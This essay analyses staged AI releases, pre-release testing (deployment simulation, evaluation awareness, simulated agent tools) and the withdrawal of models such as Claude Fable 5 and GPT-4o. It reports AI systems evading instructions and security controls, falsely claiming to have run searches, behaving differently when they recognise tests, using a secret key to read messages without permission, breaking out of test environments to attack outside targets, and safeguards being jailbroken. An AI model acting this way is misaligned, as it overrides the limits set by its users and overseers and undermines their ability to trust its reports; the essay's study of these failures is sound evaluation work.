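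A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. It said that the safeguards were now robust enough for this. Separate AI systems check each request, and if it concerns hacking, most of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity restrictions.

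It is hard to tell from the outside what changed in that week. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief first test. The company may have finished the work sooner than its June 2 statement implied. But it had not said beforehand what test result would count as strong enough, so nobody outside could check whether the safeguards had met the original standard or the company had changed it.

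By June 12 the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and it used export controls to force the model's withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method produced only routine security work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new safeguard and restored access on July 1. The safeguard blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

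The Glasswing partners could hardly have found this problem through their ordinary work, even though Amazon was one of them. They were given access to look for security flaws, which the safeguards in question exist to stop most people from doing. A trial can show how well a safeguard works only if the safeguard applies to the participants.

The restricted version has also remained available since the general release. In October Anthropic reorganised access for security professionals into three levels and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. For these partners, limited access has become a separate product, and there may never be a time when everyone gets the same model.

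### A trial among a company's own staff

The smallest trial group is the developer's own staff. OpenAI let some staff use, under monitoring, a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model began to take actions that its instructions and security controls should have prevented. Earlier models had given up at obstacles, but this one kept trying until it found a way around them. Some of its steps looked acceptable, but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

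OpenAI had not caught these failures with its existing tests. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks the work throughout and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, when the paper was written several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

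This is better evidence for starting small than Glasswing is. A limited group found something that the tests had missed, and the company could stop at once and change what it did next. OpenAI presents the episode as a success for iterative deployment. That is fair if deployment includes internal use, but no customer was involved, so the episode does not show that the company had to release the model to find these problems. One of the model's unwanted actions also had a visible effect outside the company, so the trial was not perfectly contained.

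Releasing a model to a few users is less convincing as a way to show that failures have been fixed than as a way to find them. A developer that writes new tests from the failures it has seen can expect to do better on those tests, and a few weeks without problems in a small group would not rule out new or rarer kinds of failure.

### GPT-5.6 and the June order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to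 decide which models qualified. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, and some people in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The agencies were still working on the framework when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to start with a small group that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described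 its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. But OpenAI wanted to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their normal work done.

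The general release followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Outsiders had learned little by then. On the eve of the release, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that there had been little independent review and that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees.

The rule that Guerreiro and colleagues propose includes a second decision, which OpenAI did not make, or at least not where outsiders could see it. OpenAI said on the first day that it planned a general release in the coming weeks, but did not say what result would change that plan. If no result could have changed it, the preview's only value was in the adjustments that OpenAI made to its safeguards. The government may have had its own conditions for agreeing to the wider release, but a developer would need to know them to learn from the episode how to pass the next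 review.

### Who takes part

A developer usually chooses trial users because it trusts them, which makes the trial safer but less informative. Twenty government-approved companies can tell OpenAI a good deal about how often its safeguards interrupt ordinary work, but they are very unlikely to try to forge documents or break into a hospital's computers. A trial limited to them would also have excluded the propagandists that OpenAI caught in October 2026.

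The formula for the chance of learning from a trial treats all users as alike. If the harm comes from a few malicious people whom the developer has kept out, adding more trusted users hardly raises the chance of discovering it. The danger and the information about it would both arrive with the general release. Developers try to fill this gap by hiring experts to attack their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did here, but that is still a pre-release test and doesn't replace exposure to real attackers.

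Some harms are also too rare or too slow for a small trial to detect. A failure that affects one user in a million would probably not appear among 20 companies, and a trial of 13 days could not show how a model changes the way students learn. A limited release is most useful for finding failures that are fairly common, appear quickly and show up when honest people use the model for demanding work, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model.

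A trial meant to protect important software would also differ from one meant to show how a model will be used. To learn about use, a developer would want a small group that resembles the public, and would keep it small until the results were in. If the aim were protection, it would want to include as many as possible of the organisations with the most to protect. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need access to the most advanced security tools, and OpenAI complained about its own preview partly because the preview left defenders out. On this view, each week of restricted access leaves some defenders without tools they need, even if the developer is learning from it.

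The head start also matters only until attackers have a comparable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A limited release for defence should therefore end when the important software is fixed or when attackers catch up, whichever comes first. Neither date depends on what the developer has learned about its model.

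## Can tests before release show what release would show?

A perfect pre-release test would leave nothing to learn from releasing a model, just as a perfect survey would leave nothing to learn from drilling. The effect of an imperfect test is less obvious, but it can be illustrated with Gans's model. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that the chance of harm is 0.35 and the planner can withdraw the AI. Suppose also that a free test catches some harmful models and never gives a false alarm. The planner drops any model that fails the test and decides whether to release the others.

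| Harmful models that the test catches | Value of the plan if the release reveals nothing | Value if the release reveals any harm | Gain from learning by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| All | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 |

The test is worth running whenever it catches anything. But a mediocre test makes learning by release more valuable than it would be with no test, because it removes enough of the danger to make a release worth the risk while still leaving developers something to learn from it. A test begins to replace release only when it catches most harmful models. A developer that says it has to release a model to learn about it therefore implies that its tests miss a lot.

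### Replaying old conversations

Most pre-release tests use prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they were difficult. They show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often such cases come up in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating that frequency before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened.

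OpenAI takes a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, stripped of details that identify the users. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations with it and compares the results with the forecasts.

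Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts, coding tools and anything with a file attached.

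Only the GPT-5.4 figures were forecasts in the usual sense, because the team simulated the earlier releases afterwards. The team registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, but then improved its method and registered a new set on April 20, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team looked at the results until April 21.

### How close the forecasts came

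OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7.

OpenAI also tested how well the simulation predicted which faults would become more or less common. It compared the simulation with its existing Challenging Prompts test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a fault's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%).

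That gap depends heavily on one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. If small changes also count, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Large changes matter most for a decision about release, but a developer cannot know beforehand which changes will be large.

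The simulation did worse against the much simpler method of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall. It came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score on the measure they had chosen in advance was slightly worse. The median error for GPT-5.4, calculated from their published rates, was about 1.5 with either method.

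The simulation was more useful where something had changed. In the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than the no-change assumption in 8, compared with 3 of the other 9. This table gives some of its best and worst results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
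| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was a success. False reports about tools more than tripled, and a developer that saw this forecast before a release would have had good reason to fix the problem first. However, the forecasts for harmful content were too low in 8 of the 11 categories, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

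The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This began with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the conversations it studied. When the team later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, its automated search for new faults found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. Williams and colleagues call this encouraging but limited evidence, because it is a single case of a fairly common fault.

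For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. A developer that trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had tripled. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about 3 instead of 21.

The team traced most of this error to the technical set-up. When GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users in the simulation, it still behaved differently than it had in real use. The simulation had probably generated replies slightly differently from the live product, which OpenAI says it has since corrected. Without such mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which would make the simulation a much better test. But OpenAI could measure the mismatch only because it had released the model.

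### A survey that needs earlier wells

The wildcatter in Raiffa's problem knew that a seismic survey shows no structure at 60% of dry sites. People can learn a frequency like that only by surveying sites and then drilling them. Deployment Simulation relies on releases in the same way. It also replays conversations that people had with an earlier model, so a company that had never released a model would have nothing to replay. The method helps a developer learn more from its past releases.

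Such a company could use other people's conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Users had shared these chats in return for free access to two older OpenAI models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the test correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could get some useful information this way, though these conversations also exist only because OpenAI had released the models.

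OpenAI has checked its forecasts only on models it later released. If an unfavorable forecast led it to hold a model back, it would never find out whether the forecast was right. Oil operators have the same problem with sites they abandon after a discouraging survey.

Replaying old conversations works best if people will use the new model much as they used the old one. GPT-5 and its three successors came out within about seven months, and the largest errors came less from changes in what people asked than from the technical set-up. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a big jump in what a model can do. Nobody asked an older model for things it plainly could not do, so the old conversations will not contain such requests.

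The simulation also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how the user responds. In early experiments, simulating longer conversations did not make the forecasts noticeably better. But those forecasts were of how often faults occur in single replies, and the slow social effects that worry Gans and propagandists' reactions to a ban do not appear in a single reply.

Even for ordinary faults, the information goes out of date quickly. The typical category of fault varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that weekly variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

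### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested, and its test results will then make it look safer than it is. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Seismic surveys for oil don't have this problem, because rock reflects sound the same way whether or not anyone plans to drill.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, and that an unsafe model misbehaves in a certain test 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2%. But if an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 12%. If an unsafe model always recognises the test and behaves well, the chance stays at 20% after a pass.

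To measure how recognisable their tests were, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly from users who were trying out the model themselves or wanted help with schoolwork.

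The figure for traditional tests is less worrying than it sounds, because the model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and a model that recognises a mathematics exam has little reason to answer differently. It is more worrying when a model considers who might be checking its work. GPT-5.2 did this in its written reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones, 62% of tests designed to catch a model deceiving or sabotaging the people it works for, and 76% of tests of whether it would cheat to get a better score. Traditional tests therefore differ most from real use when they test for deception, sabotage and cheating, where developers most need to know how a model behaves when nobody seems to be checking.

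Other companies have found the same tendency. Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than earlier models did, and that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

Testers of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had more trouble. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version. At the highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

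### Testing models that act

Work in which a model takes actions is harder to replay. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files and contact other computers. Testers often can't re-create all of that exactly, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against real people outside the test, though the institute says no harm resulted.

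To solve this, OpenAI has a second AI model simulate the tools. When the agent gives a command, the second model makes up a plausible result. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to a coding agent. It then showed a judge, also an AI model, one real and one simulated version of each task and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model a copy of the code, a record of the original session and examples of past results, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

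OpenAI used the same approach before releasing Astra. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 serious violations, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 on the same tasks. In one case, somebody asked Astra to find out why a program was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the running program and used it to read the company's messages without asking.

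This simulation was less convincing than the one for ordinary chat. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives little weight to the last figure because the original sessions came from several models. After OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between the two models therefore seems fairly solid, but the violation rate itself could be too low. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, who give a coding agent different work than outside customers do.

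The UK institute also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to have been left on by mistake, while other AI models simulated everything outside the exercise. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Simulating the targets meant that nobody was harmed, but it can also make a test easier to recognise. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's behaviour.

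### The arithmetic of rare events

Some harms are so rare that a test of practical size will probably miss them. If a harm occurs once per million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in 200,000 test conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^200,000, or about 18%. If people had 100 million conversations a day with the released model, the same harm would occur about 100 times a day.

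| How often the harm occurs | Chance that it appears in 200,000 conversations | Chance in 700,000 | Cases a day in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 | 86% | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Once in 1 million | 18% | 50% | 100 |
| Once in 10 million | 2% | 7% | 10 |

For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm even once, a developer would need about 3 million conversations.

The figure of 100 million conversations a day is probably low for ChatGPT. Its users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*, so 100 million conversations would have to average 25 prompts each. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* notes that OpenAI has not published a later daily figure, but the number of prompts must be higher by now. ChatGPT grew from a little over 500 million weekly users in mid-2025 to 1.2 billion by November 2026,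 according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often over time.

OpenAI says its simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the new model received all 2.5 billion daily messages, a fault just below that limit could occur more than 12,000 times a day.

A release makes rare harms happen, but someone still has to notice them. To look for new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4, the team examined the sample of 700,000, in which a one-in-a-million harm had only an even chance of appearing. The team also assumed that its search would reliably find a new fault only if the sample contained at least ten examples, so it could rule out only faults that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. For anything rarer, a developer depends on complaints,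 news reports or monitoring of all its traffic. Users will probably report a model that deletes their files, but they are much less likely to report one that quietly makes up a fact.

Testers can find some rare harms with fewer conversations by focusing on the kinds where those harms are likely. Suppose a harm occurs in one in a million conversations, but only in those about one subject, which make up a thousandth of the total. Within that subject it occurs once in 1,000 conversations, so a test of 5,000 of them would have a 99% chance of finding it. Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations in the sample and then adjusting the estimate to account for the extra ones. This method only works if the developer has some idea of which conversations are risky.

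Developers sometimes learn what to test for from an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into outside companies, the company built a test from the hardest examples of the kind of hacking exercise that had prompted the breakout. It added a tempting shortcut that the model had no permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting. Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. But a random sample of conversations would rarely have contained such a situation, and with the test OpenAI found a large difference between the two models without having to release Astra.

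### A question for the laboratory

A test can also answer some questions better than a release can. One is whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work that could be misused, such as work that might contribute to a biological weapon.

Written tests cannot settle whether a model would help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the best models already score higher than experts on questions about biology and laboratory methods. But a beginner may not know what to ask, or may be unable to follow the answer in the laboratory. The few earlier studies in which people did the laboratory work were short or had no more than about ten participants.

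In the 2026 study, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. They registered their analysis before they knew who had been in which group. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks, though anyone relying on the written tests alone would probably have expected a large difference.

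Releasing the model would have been a poor way to find this out. A developer cannot see which users go into a laboratory or how they would have done without the model, and the clearest sign of harm would be an attack. The trial had a comparison group and needed only 153 people. Researchers could run the same trial with an unreleased model.

The result does not rule out a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size and half of one group completed a task, the other group's completion rate would have had to be about 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. The result also applies only to the models the novices used. By the time the study appeared in February 2026, OpenAI alone had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. To get such a result before release, a developer would have to hold the model back while the trial ran.

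## Can a release be undone?

An operator who drills a dry hole can plug it and leave. The operator loses the money spent on drilling, but nobody relies on the well. A developer that regrets releasing an AI model has more to undo. It may want to cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, or recover copies that people have downloaded. It may also want to reverse the effects of the model's output, or move users off a model they have come to rely on.

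In Gans's model, the planner can take back either all of an AI or none of it, but most releases can be partly undone. Take the same numbers as before (a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9), and suppose that a release to everyone reveals any harm by the second period. The planner can then withdraw a harmful AI, but this stops only part of the later damage.

| Share of later damage that withdrawal stops | Highest acceptable chance of harm | Value of a release if the chance of harm is 0.30 |
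|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| 25% or less | 0.25 | −0.38 |

In the last row, the planner gains nothing by withdrawing the AI even after learning that it is harmful, because withdrawal also ends the benefits. The limit is therefore 0.25, the same as for a planner who learns nothing. If the chance of harm is 0.30, withdrawal must stop about 60% of the later damage for the release to be worthwhile.

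### Switching off a hosted model

Most frontier models are hosted, so users send requests to computers the developer controls and never have a copy of the model. In June 2026, the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which tested how quickly a developer can shut down a hosted model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

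The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Willison (2026) ran a program that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it got its first error at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw a model that it said was available to hundreds of millions of people.

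Anthropic's other models kept working. 9to5Mac reports that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new sessions ran on the user's default model or on the older Opus 4.8. Programmers who had built Fable 5 into their own software had to switch to another model themselves.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1. At that point Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

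Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what the withdrawal cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that in May the company was earning revenue at a rate of more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, all its products together would have brought in about $2.4 billion while Fable 5 was unavailable, which is a rough upper limit on the lost revenue. The actual loss was probably a small part of this, because customers could still use the other models and Anthropic had not planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 until after June 22.

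The company's share prospectus says that the government could take similar action in future and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warns of material revenue losses, but that warning concerns an earlier dispute, in which the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

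FutureSearch forecast how the ban would affect Anthropic's plan to go public, then repeated the forecast after the ban ended. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It judged that half to three quarters of the damage to the pessimistic case had been reversed. The rest remained because the government had shown that it could impose such a ban. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries. These are forecasts and opinions, and nobody seems to have measured how many customers left.

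The withdrawal may have done little to reduce the danger that prompted it. Fable 5 had demonstrated how to exploit one of the software flaws in Amazon's report, and in Anthropic's tests even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, anyone who wanted that help could still get it from another model.

### Copies that people have downloaded

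A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. Alibaba, a Chinese company, does this with many of its Qwen models. In November 2026, Willison (2026) was running one of them, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop. Alibaba could remove the weights from its own site, but it cannot make a copy on someone else's laptop return an error the way Fable 5 did in June.

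In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Once a model's weights leave the developer's computers, a limited release can become a general one without the developer's consent.

American companies have built Chinese open models into their products. Airbnb's CEO, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service system. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the developer changes its mind about the release. In June the US government only had to write to Anthropic, but if it banned American companies from using Chinese open models, it would have to make each company comply.

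Downloadable models are also harder to repair. The publisher can offer a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it. By contrast, when Anthropic trained a new safeguard for Fable 5, the safeguard applied to every user from the day the model came back.

A developer that releases its model's weights also sees less of what people do with the model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards, whereas Alibaba cannot see what somebody does with Qwen on a laptop. Outside researchers can examine downloaded weights much more closely than a hosted model, so the developer may learn more from their findings about how its model works. But it will probably learn less about misuse, and will be less able to stop any it discovers.

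### What the model has already produced

Withdrawing a model doesn't remove what it has already written. Various outlets had already published the Iranian propagandists' articles by the time OpenAI banned the accounts used to write them. OpenAI could publicise the deception, but only the outlets could take the articles down.

How much this matters depends on whether the output can be made harmless. A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until people install a patch, so Anthropic can limit the damage by warning whoever maintains the software, though Project Glasswing showed how slow this can be. In the June case there was little to repair, because the flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known. Instructions for making a biological weapon would be much worse, because no patch can make them harmless.

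Users also learn how to get past a model's safeguards, and they can pass the method on. Anthropic has proposed scoring such methods partly by how easily others could obtain them, with a low score for one that takes specialist knowledge and a high score for one that is already online. Anthropic can block a published method in its own products, as it did with Amazon's method, but the method may still work on other companies' models.

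### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) noted that ordinary users got no notice period. Their old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5.

Many users were furious. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some had used the older models as therapists or friends. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had "helped me through anxiety, depression" and other dark periods. Altman seemed a bit surprised by how attached people were to particular models.

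Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. By August 12 it was on the standard menu for all of them, VentureBeat reported, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before removing it again. In January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final removal, according to Dataconomy. It removed the model on February 13, despite a second round of protests.

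By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It had also used their complaints to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise. This suggests that most people can give up a model within six months if they have an acceptable replacement. But the figure is partly OpenAI's doing, since it had made GPT-5 the default and offered GPT-4o only to paying users. And if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's weekly users, at least half a million people were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

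Even then, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains, software developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface, so users might meet it again inside another company's product. Large customers can also turn on some older models for a limited time if their work depends on them, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

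OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to move people to a newer product, not because it had decided the model was dangerous. But critics had called one version so agreeable that it was borderline sycophantic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If some users loved the model for that trait, the people most exposed to the fault were the ones who fought hardest to keep the model. A developer that withdrew such a model for safety reasons could expect the same protests, and the sudden loss might leave some users worse off.

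### Whether the developer would stop

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to invest further later. Drilling one well to decide about the next looks like one, and so does releasing one model to decide about its successor. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that businesses use the term too loosely. An option limits losses because the investor can abandon it after bad news, so splitting a large investment into small ones does not limit the loss if the firm always makes the next one.

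The two invented oil sites from earlier show how much the plan's value depends on whether the driller stops after a dry first well. If success at the first site raises the chance of oil at the second to 0.6, the plan is worth 5 to a driller who always stops and −20 to one who never stops. It breaks even if he stops 80% of the time, so a driller who would stop less often than that should not drill the first well.

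Adner and Levinthal think that firms often fail to stop projects, partly because failure is hard to prove. A technology that misses its target might succeed with more time and money, or with different customers. The firm also has no set date on which it must decide. Executives with many projects can accept losing one, but that project's managers may think their careers depend on it. Staff at one high-technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that kept surviving after the company had formally agreed to end them. GPT-4o also got a reprieve after OpenAI decided to withdraw it.

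Their remedy is to set the goals, deadlines and stopping conditions before a project starts. A firm that sticks to those conditions, however, may abandon a project that has failed at its original purpose but led to something else of value.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real options as engines of choice and heterogeneity*, rejected such narrow conditions and held that an option has value if it offers future choices and the potential for exclusive access to the results. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that investing more and more in a failing project is mainly a problem outside unregulated for-profit firms. That may well be true of projects that lose money, but it is much less reassuring about an AI model that makes money and harms other people, because the profit gives the firm a reason to continue. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options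 and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics treated abandonment as merely a problem of implementation and ignored what a firm gives up by making it easy.

Safeguards for AI models show how hard it is to prove failure. Anthropic says it probably can't make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a jailbreak doesn't show that a release has failed. The company can fix the problem and carry on, as it did with Fable 5. That may be the right decision each time, but unless the company has said what would count as failure, it could go on making repairs indefinitely. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the worst jailbreaks on its proposed scale, but it does not give a score at which it would withdraw the model.

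Anthropic withdrew the model in June under a legal order, and it objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence that Anthropic can switch off a model than that it would choose to. But Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, which would make stopping a release depend less on the developer's choice.

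Anthropic's finances give it reasons to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 17 times its annualized revenue in May, although its revenue has been growing fast. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if AI does not help build its next models.

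But the company has $131 billion in cash and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it could probably survive for months without its best model. Its legal form also leaves it some freedom. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects. Trustees with no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of the directors. The founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These rules allow Anthropic to withdraw a model even when doing so is expensive, but they don't define when it must.

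A developer can give up one version of a model much more easily than a whole line of them. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it, and in 2025 it rolled back a faulty GPT-4o update within days. In both cases it had another version ready. No leading developer seems to have permanently withdrawn its best model for safety reasons without a replacement, so there is little evidence about whether one would.

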